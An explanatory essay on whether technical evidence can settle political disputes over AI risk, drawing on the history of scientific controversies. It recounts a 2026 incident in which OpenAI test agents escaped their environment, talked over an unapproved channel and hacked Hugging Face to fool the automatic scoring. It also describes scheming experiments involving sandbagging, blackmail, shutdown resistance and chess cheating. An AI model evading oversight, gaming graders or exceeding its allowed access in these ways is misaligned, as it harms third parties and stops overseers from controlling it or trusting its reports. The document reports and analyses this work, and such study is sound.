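# Why technical evidence about AI risk may fail to settle political disputes

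## What would it mean for evidence to settle a dispute about AI risk?

Disputes about AI risk concern how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how soon, and what governments and companies should do about it. The feared harms include cyberattacks, biological weapons built with a model's help, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Governments and AI companies increasingly bring technical evidence to these disputes by testing what models can do, letting outsiders check a company's safety work, and studying the computations inside models. The disputes have also become political, and in 2026 an AI security incident turned into a political fight in the United States. Calling for more evidence is easier than saying what that evidence would have to do to settle a dispute.

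### Three kinds of evidence

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a common test of hacking skills. The testers hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a target computer system and give the model software tools to find it. A program scores the attempt. Companies also have outsiders run similar tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks received versions of the model with and without its safety mitigations. The testers wanted to measure what the model knew, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still know how to carry one out.

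An audit is an examination of a company's models, records or safety claims by someone outside the team responsible for them. OpenAI arranged a modest one for its release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked external assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

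*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes far more thorough audits. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, of which the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

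Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even about addition, which is a case for checking such accounts by other means when the subject is more serious.

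### From a test score to a policy

Take an invented case. A model breaks into eight of ten practice networks, and a legislator proposes that companies should need a licence before releasing any model that can do this. Five claims lie between the score and the licence:

1. The model did this in the test.
2. It could do so in the world.
3. Harm is likely.
4. This rule would reduce it.
5. The rule is worth its cost.

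People can disagree about any of these steps, and the score is direct evidence only for the first. Even there, they can disagree about elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Testers who make too little effort underestimate what the model can do. The AI Security Institute warns that testers can also overestimate it if they tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for the test.

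The second claim is about a real network rather than the practice one, and a real network may have alert defenders and unfamiliar software. The Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a result in one area, good or bad, is weak evidence about the others.

The third claim requires that somebody wants to do the damage and that the model gives them something they lack. Testers can study part of this by comparing people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. For the rest, the Institute relies on risk modelling, which maps the specific ways a capability could lead to harm. The Institute holds that nobody can turn evaluation results into a risk assessment without such modelling. At the time, the Institute also thought the science was too young for an independent evaluator to certify any system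 as safe.

The fourth claim is about the licence rather than the model. If attackers can download a comparable model from another country, a domestic licence may do little to reduce the danger, however accurate the test was. The fifth claim is about how much delay, expense and lost benefit people should accept for a given reduction in danger. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about that.

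Differences over individual claims compound. Two people might both accept the test result completely, but one gives each of the next three claims a 90 percent chance of being true, provided the claim before it is true, while the other gives each of them 50 percent. Multiplying the three figures leaves the first person about 73 percent confident that the licence would reduce a real harm, and the second only 12.5 percent. A better test of the model's hacking would not necessarily bring them closer, because they already agree about the test result. The second person might still support the licence if the possible harm were grave enough and the licence cost little.

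### How controversies end

Scholars of science call the end of a controversy "closure". Much of their vocabulary comes from a project that ran in the United States from 1978 to 1982 and led to *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), a volume of essays by philosophers, historians and others. Its cases were the supposed cancer remedy Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. All four mixed questions of fact with questions about what people ought to do.

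In the book's first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp pointed out that the word "closure" ordinarily covers both disputes that end because somebody has found the final answer and disputes that end without one, perhaps without reaching the truth. This broad sense is the useful one for a political question. Closure here means that the dispute is no longer a live public question, whether or not the winning view is correct.

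*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) sets out three ways a controversy can end, as distinguished by another contributor, the philosopher Ernan McMullin. "Resolution" comes through evidence and reasoning, by the standards of the science itself. "Closure", which McMullin used in a narrower sense than Beauchamp, comes through something else, such as politics or ethics; a new law or a court ruling would be typical. "Abandonment" happens when the participants forget the matter or die. Vallverdú's example of abandonment is the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi over whether the nervous system consists of separate cells. The example is imperfect, since later evidence vindicated Cajal on the main point. Controversies often end in more than one of these ways at once.

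Beauchamp's scheme has five types. The examples below are illustrations from various fields.

| Type of closure | How the dispute ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning show that one side is right | In the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, after magnetic surveys showed the ocean floor spreading |
| Consensus | The participants agree that the results are good enough, without a decisive proof | In the 1970s physicists set aside Joseph Weber's reported detections of gravitational waves, though no single experiment had refuted them |
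| Procedure | A set procedure delivers a decision | In 1974 members of the American Psychiatric Association voted to uphold the removal of homosexuality from its list of disorders |
| Natural death | People lose interest or turn to another problem | The fear that fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer faded when airlines did not buy the fleets |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a bargain that each can live with | In the early 1990s American steelmakers, unions, environmental groups and regulators bargained over emission limits for coke ovens |

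Evidence can settle a dispute by itself only in the first row, though it may still matter a great deal in the others. Psychiatrists had research on homosexuality to consider before they voted, and the parties to a negotiation bargain partly over what each could prove. So saying that evidence settled a dispute may mean that it changed the minds of those who disagreed, or only that it helped someone in authority make a decision. When a court or legislature decides while the disagreement continues, the closure is procedural. That may be enough for a government that has to act soon, but it will not satisfy anyone who hopes that a good enough test will make opponents or supporters of AI regulation admit they were wrong.

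A dispute settled by procedure can also reopen, as the history of saccharin shows. Chemists discovered the sweetener in 1878, and it soon threatened the sugar industry and the revenue European states drew from sugar. According to Vallverdú, governments banned saccharin, allowed it during both world wars when sugar ran short, and restored the bans between the wars. In the United States, the government chemist Harvey Wiley thought it was harmful. President Theodore Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, replied, "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot."

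The science was uncertain enough for each side to keep arguing. Saccharin could contain as many as 31 impurities, depending on the manufacturing method, and many experimenters did not record which kind they had tested. Its safety came into question again in 1977, under an American law that required zero risk, and the scientific disputes lasted until 2000. Regulators ruled on saccharin several times over that century, and their decisions followed the sugar supply at least as closely as they followed the toxicology.

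Whether evidence settles a dispute also depends on where the dispute takes place. *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions* (1987), a study in *Scientific Controversies*, applies Beauchamp's types of closure to arguments over biomedical ethics in the Soviet Union. It argues that local history and politics undermine any attempt to find one best method of closure for every country and issue. The same evaluation of an AI model might therefore settle a question in one country and leave it open in another.

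### How American judges screen expert evidence

Courts have long made decisions while experts disagree. In the United States, a judge first rules on admissibility, or whether the jury may hear the expert evidence. The main tests for admissibility come from two cases.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder tried to introduce the result of a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court refused, holding that a scientific technique must have won general acceptance in its own field before a court will admit it. Under this rule, judges need only find out what the relevant specialists think, rather than assess the science themselves. But the rule can shut out a sound new method and let in an unsound old one, and its results depend heavily on who counts as a member of the field.

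The Supreme Court replaced that test in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects, and the question was whether a jury could hear their experts. The Court told judges to assess whether an expert's method was reliable. It suggested they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether standards control its use. General acceptance is now one factor among several. Some state courts still use *Frye*. Lawyers argued much of the later dispute over DNA evidence under these two tests.

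The *Daubert* questions suit AI evidence fairly well, though some are hard to apply. Other testers can repeat a capability evaluation if the company gives them access to the model. An error rate is harder to establish, because it requires a set of cases with known answers.

Passing either test only makes the evidence admissible. The other side can still cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the jurors may believe neither. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in his *Daubert* opinion that scientific conclusions are always open to revision, while the law "must resolve disputes finally and quickly".

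### Is the dispute about measurement?

Many people who produce evidence about AI expect better measurement to bring more agreement, and their argument is reasonable. Outsiders currently see little of what goes on inside AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. People who cannot check a company's claims have good reason to doubt them, and how much they doubt them will tend to depend on how far they already trust the company. Independent experts with enough access to check the claims could remove that cause of disagreement. Brundage and colleagues hope that auditing would give justified confidence even to strong sceptics of the companies.

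Others think the dispute is about who should hold power over the technology, who should bear its risks and how far government should reach, rather than about measurement. They think people argue over test results because facts are a respectable thing to argue about. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a milder, more general point in its subtitle, that even for scientists, policy decisions involve much more than science. Engelhardt and Caplan drew a similar lesson from their four cases, in which ethical, economic and political interests shaped the debate along with the facts.

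Evidence could address only some of the objections to adding fluoride to drinking water. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards (1995) compared ways of explaining this dispute and the one over vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Trials found less tooth decay among children in cities with fluoridated water. Some opponents questioned the trials or feared damage to health, and better studies could in principle address those concerns. Others objected to compulsory medication, and evidence about tooth decay could not answer that objection.

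The vitamin C dispute was closer to a dispute about facts. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses could control cancer or ease it. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no such effect, but the results did not persuade Pauling. Martin and Richards present two readings of the dispute. On the first, the trials refuted the claim, and the remaining question was why people still believed it. On the second, the trials reflected the researchers' own ideas of how a cancer drug ought to work, and the dispute ended because Pauling lost his professional platform and further trials did not go ahead.

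If poor measurement is the main obstacle to agreement about AI risk, opponents who agree on a test in advance should move closer together after seeing the result. If it is not, they may accept the result and go on to argue about whether harm is likely or a proposed rule is worth having.

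## What happened when an AI security incident became a political fight in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, events in the United States roughly tested whether technical evidence could settle a political dispute about AI risk. AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company during an internal test. Investigators published a long account of what the agents had done, and within three weeks President Donald Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax.

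### The attack and its discovery

An agent is an AI model that works through a long task independently, using software tools. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and many agents assigned those targets began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages over a channel OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,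 which is available to the public.

For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to trace the break-in to their own agents, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates OpenAI's missed chances back to late May, when one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

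People were arguing about the attack before they knew much about it. On 23 July, *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) linked to a commentary whose title asked whether this was a runaway agent "or a very bad marketing stunt". That suspicion became less plausible on 29 July, when Hugging Face, the victim, published its own technical account with evidence from its systems.

Others accepted that the incident had happened but disagreed about what it implied. Some safety experts thought it showed that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking capability, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. People also argued over using the word "magic" for what future AI might do. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected to the word because sceptics had once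 said that AI companies would need magic to get billions of dollars of computing power, and the companies then got it by ordinary means.

### Two reports on one day

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and a separate team published a 91-page one. The team's members were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

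OpenAI's report covered the period from before the attack to the days after it. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini noticed that the report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the sample messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed with OpenAI's report, mainly because the company had reflected so little on its own decisions and safety culture, but he found the outside report far more alarming.

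It also corrected early accounts, which said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce passing answers and attacked mostly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Jackson and Ford, writing a day later, still repeated the earlier account.

The three investigators had agreed their terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer, on matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour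 had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the repairs it was planning.

Within those limits, the team had generous access. They received about 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut that model down and closed it to its own researchers too. For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts OpenAI had chosen. They received the much fuller set only for the third visit, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding had "shifted greatly" on that visit. Their findings would have been noticeably different if they had kept to the original two days.

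OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, except for a general description of the terms. As a safeguard, the investigators included a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not disclosed in the text, and they wrote that it had not. One cut that they did mark concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which bears closely on why the attack happened. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

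Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the three-person team had too much material to read, so it used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits on AI analysis. The team took no payment, but it received the credits for free. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

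Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for letting outsiders investigate at all, and they respected the people it chose. But they objected that a company with a great deal to lose "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and would also decide what to do next. Cotra agreed that nobody should have to rely on companies volunteering for such investigations. METR had already proposed a more regular system, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the worst of them or at least review the company's work.

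These terms weaken some conclusions much more than others. Readers can still be confident that the attack happened, because the victim also documented it, and fairly confident about its scale. The investigators sampled 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents whose transcripts they held accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of those transcripts had small gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90 percent of what agents did there. But the report cannot show that the problem was confined to those weeks or that OpenAI has fixed it.

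Any bias could run in either direction. If OpenAI wanted to protect its reputation, it would have played the attack down, which makes the embarrassing facts that remained after its review more believable. Readers who think AI companies profit from frightening people would instead suspect OpenAI of exaggerating the attack, and would find those facts less believable. By mid-September, some people in the White House shared that suspicion.

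### Warnings and the word "hoax"

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced development in response to the attack, then helped rally the industry behind an open letter in late August. Platformer's column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggested that people should perhaps listen when an industry begs for a slowdown.

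Members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He thought it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

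People inside the industry then issued a series of warnings. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at roughly 10 percent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worried that in six to twelve months "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman backed him that weekend.

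Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and comparing it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) noted that Trump grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The comparison gave people who had sided with him in those disputes a familiar way to think about this one.

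David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts now suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop". He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Many Republicans disagreed with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax" and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Representative Ralph Norman, who is usually close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended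 the president, saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

Johnson and Tillis may have disagreed less than it seemed. Johnson rejected a forecast of extinction, while Tillis said there was a real danger. A person could hold both views, but the word "hoax" made this easy to miss.

### The sceptics' arguments

The sceptics' main argument was that AI companies had a commercial motive for their warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans in Congress who trusted the technology but not the biggest AI companies, and who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Sacks and his co-hosts linked the alarm to growing competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download, against the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Strict rules can benefit a large company if complying costs its smaller competitors more.

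Trump, by contrast, suggested that regulation would ruin the companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the companies, they would be unlikely to profit by asking for them. Both versions treat the request as suspicious, but they cannot both be right about what the rules would do. A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit, but that motive is a good reason to have someone else check the claim. Independent checking is difficult while the companies control the data.

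Trump argued that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States, and wrote of the campaign against AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China". This argument does not depend on anyone's motives. It is partly a claim about the harm that limits would do, and partly the familiar doubt about whether a domestic rule can stop a danger from abroad. Altman replied that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but he also said the companies needed the government's help with international coordination. He and Trump therefore agreed that other countries mattered, but disagreed about whether to race them or bargain with them.

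Sacks also thought that companies could restrain themselves. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he put the responsibility on developers and called the mood "a panic". OpenAI slowed down and tightened its monitoring after the attack without being legally required to, which gives him some support. But it had signs of trouble for weeks before the attack and did not act on them in time. Restraint by one company also may not spread to others. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding when OpenAI announced a brief pause in training.

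Trump seems to have objected to standing rules that would bind companies, and perhaps presidents, in advance. He did not object to government power over AI companies itself. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

### From September to December

Congress did little at first. When Raw Story reported the Republican split on 18 September, the House had already adjourned until after the midterm elections and the Senate was due to leave within weeks. The House had just passed an AI bill, but it dealt with the electricity costs of data centres. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill to set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. In October Politico published a second proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating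 in Congress. Safety advocates were already calling it weaker than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

State officials had more immediate powers. California's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice had also served one by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The department had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure only a year before. Unlike the August investigation, a subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill, but officials need not publish what they learn.

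In September Trump wrote that a clever president was a sufficient guardrail. In November he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

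### What people accepted and what they fought over

The five claims that lead from a test score to a policy help to sort all this out.

| Claim | What the attack contributed | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The models did it in the test | Two reports and the victim's own account | Very little, after an early suggestion of a stunt |
| They could do it in the world | The agents broke into a real company | Whether models that customers use would do the same |
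| Serious harm is likely | An intrusion that no person had ordered | Forecasts of internet takeover or extinction |
| A given rule would reduce the harm | Almost nothing | Federal testing, a slower pace or self-restraint |
| The rule is worth its cost | Nothing | The race with China, growth, and the power of government |

The attack went further than a capability test can because its target was real, but the second claim is still open to some doubt. OpenAI had run the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and had let some of them reason for far longer than customers can. A sceptic could fairly say that the attack only showed what a model can do under unusual conditions. But those conditions existed inside a leading AI company, which failed to notice the attack.

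In the posts quoted by ABC News and Basu, Trump does not deny that the attack took place. He and his allies challenged the third claim and the motives of the people making it, then the cost of any remedy. More detail about what happened in July could have done little to answer them. Whether a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year depended on models that did not yet exist, and no investigator had examined whether a federal testing programme would have prevented the attack. The investigators' terms also excluded OpenAI's own safeguards, so the report was weakest where legislators most needed help.

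### Other explanations

The evidence does not by itself explain the Republican break with Trump, because Hawley was already a critic. In January, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him as betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs could turn his party against the technology companies. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that by March Republicans were disagreeing in public about how far Congress should go. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), published in May, mentions the bill that Hawley wrote with Blumenthal. He had chosen that remedy before the attack, which gave him a new argument for it.

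An election was also 49 days away, as Johnson pointed out, and Senator Kevin Cramer judged Trump's stance by its popularity, calling it "the least popular position in America". Hallas traces the September push for reform to Coxon's resignation. When reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up during his visit to Congress, he answered "Not really", according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. On the same visit, he said he was open to mandatory testing before release and that federal independent auditing made a lot of sense.

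The reports may still have had some effect. Tillis appealed to evidence, and without the investigation fewer Republicans might have felt able to contradict the president. Finding out would require knowing what each lawmaker thought before and after learning what happened in July, which quotations from a single week in September can't show.

Trump's shift is the hardest to interpret. He may have come to think the danger was real. But he could also welcome an understanding with Xi while still believing the warnings were a hoax, because it would weaken his main practical objection, that American restraint gives China the lead.

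## Can a test of dangerous capabilities show that it measured the right thing?

Most evidence about dangerous AI comes from tests, which leave more room for argument than a real attack like the one on Hugging Face. If a test finds a danger, a sceptic can say that the testers set up a situation bound to produce one. If it finds nothing, someone more worried can say that the testers didn't try hard enough. Either complaint may be right. Testers can't simply check the result against the correct answer, because they run the test to find out what that answer is.

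Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, studied the same problem in physics for more than forty years. His main case had almost no political stakes, yet physicists could not settle it just by repeating the experiment.

### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. A wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Because other things also shake a bar, Weber ran two bars in different places and counted the moments when both jumped together. He then shifted one record in time and counted again, to find how many coincidences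 to expect by chance. If the unshifted records had more, something outside had probably disturbed both bars.

In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting gravitational waves. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's guide to Collins's work on the case, gives the rate as about seven a day. Other physicists found this hard to believe, because a universe giving off so much energy would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none.

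The six failures to detect gravitational waves are less conclusive than they sound. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics criticised five of them. The detectors differed in their materials, electronics and statistical methods, and any of those differences might explain why a detector missed the waves.

*Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains why more attempts would not necessarily have helped. Running a delicate experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the usual way to tell whether someone has done it properly is to see whether they got the right result. In Weber's case, people disagreed about what the right result was. They would trust a result only if it came from a good instrument, but they judged the instrument by whether its result was right. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

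When Collins asked physicists how they decided whose experiments to believe, they mentioned things such as a colleague's honesty, the prestige of a university, the size of a laboratory and even nationality. He concluded that no purely scientific criteria were available, but Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, because physicists might use such things as a shortcut even when better criteria exist.

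Belief in Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves collapsed around 1975. Until then, most published reports of failing to detect them had been ambivalent, because the experimenter might have missed the waves through lack of skill. Cardiff University's summary of Collins's research credits Richard Garwin with the first flatly negative statements in print, which seemed to prompt others to be as blunt. Garwin's group had set out to end the dispute, and one member told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace". Weber and his supporters never accepted that he had not detected the waves.

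Physicists rejected Weber's detections, and he lost his reputation, but the search for gravitational waves continued because physicists still thought the waves existed. Relativity predicted them, though it also predicted that they would be far too weak for his bars to detect several a day. By 1982 the astronomers Joseph Taylor and Joel Weisberg had also shown that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy at about the rate relativity predicted for a pair giving off gravitational waves. So there was good reason to build more sensitive detectors. Collins counts about half a dozen further claims of detection before 2015, each of which started a fierce argument and was eventually rejected.

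### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, answered Collins in 1994 in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. He thought physicists had good evidence for rejecting Weber's results and had used it sensibly. Their main tool was calibration, feeding a signal of known size into an instrument to see whether it registers. Weber's critics calibrated their bars with electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors proved at least as sensitive as his. They also analyzed their own data with his preferred method and still found nothing.

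The critics also found plain mistakes. Weber had reported coincidences between his detector and one run by another physicist, David Douglass, but the two laboratories had recorded the time in different time zones. The events he thought were simultaneous had happened four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused the coincidences, so his analysis must have been able to produce false signals.

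Collins pointed out that calibration assumes the artificial signal acts like the real one. An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. One physicist objected to the pulses for that reason and tried to calibrate his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Weber could have made the same objection, and Collins thinks he weakened his position by agreeing to the test.

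*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between Franklin and Collins. The experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but there were good reasons to trust some of the people involved more than others. The time-zone mistake, for example, was a fair reason to doubt Weber's other reported detections, though it did not disprove them all. It seems that physicists were reasonable to stop believing Weber, as Franklin argues, even though no single result obliged them to, as Collins argues.

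### Signals planted in secret

The detectors that finally succeeded were interferometers, which use lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. They had to register changes of about a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. A few people in the project secretly inserted fake signals to make the scientists practise on them. Two of these "blind injections" became known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog. The team had written up Big Dog as a discovery before the organisers revealed it was fake.

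An injection of this kind is a known-answer test, which tries a method on cases where the organisers know the answer and the analysts do not. It goes further than Weber's pulses because it tests the people as well as the equipment. Collins watched the team analyse both fakes and saw that the data alone did not settle the answer. The analysts relied on many habits and assumptions that they could not prove, and they had to reach agreement through discussion. But they could then find out whether their answer was right, which Weber's critics could never do with a real signal.

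A real signal arrived on 14 September 2015. Collins first took it for another false alarm, but by that Thursday he was convinced, and when the team announced it the following February, hardly anyone in mainstream physics doubted it. Collins refuses, as a matter of method, to explain that agreement by saying that the waves were real, but an outsider can give that explanation. Two detectors far apart had recorded the same pattern, it matched the theory, and the team had practised on fake signals. In 2017 telescopes also saw light from a collision whose waves the detectors had picked up, which gave a check that did not depend on the detectors.

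### "You made it do that"

AI testers often measure loosely defined properties. Researchers who study "scheming", for example, ask whether AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals that their developers don't want. They usually put a model in a fictional situation and record what it does. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the subject.

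A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". Herb Terrace of Columbia University hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, but when he recorded every exchange between the animal and its trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. The animal might only have learned to keep signing until food arrived, and its longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. After Terrace published, funding for research on ape language disappeared.

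Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming research. One famous story is that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat it tend to leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects because the testers told them to. That shows they can underperform on request, which is less alarming than doing it unasked. In a third, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the testers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

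A frightening scenario can also make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down sometimes fails to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing that with a harmless conflict, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model is about as inconsistent when recommending dessert, the shutdown result mostly reflects contradictory instructions.

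They do accept that OpenAI's model o3 cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games. An artificial scenario can also show that a behaviour is possible, even if it can't show how common the behaviour would be. The July attack is hard to dismiss as contrived, because OpenAI was trying to measure its agents' hacking skill, not to tempt them into misbehaving.

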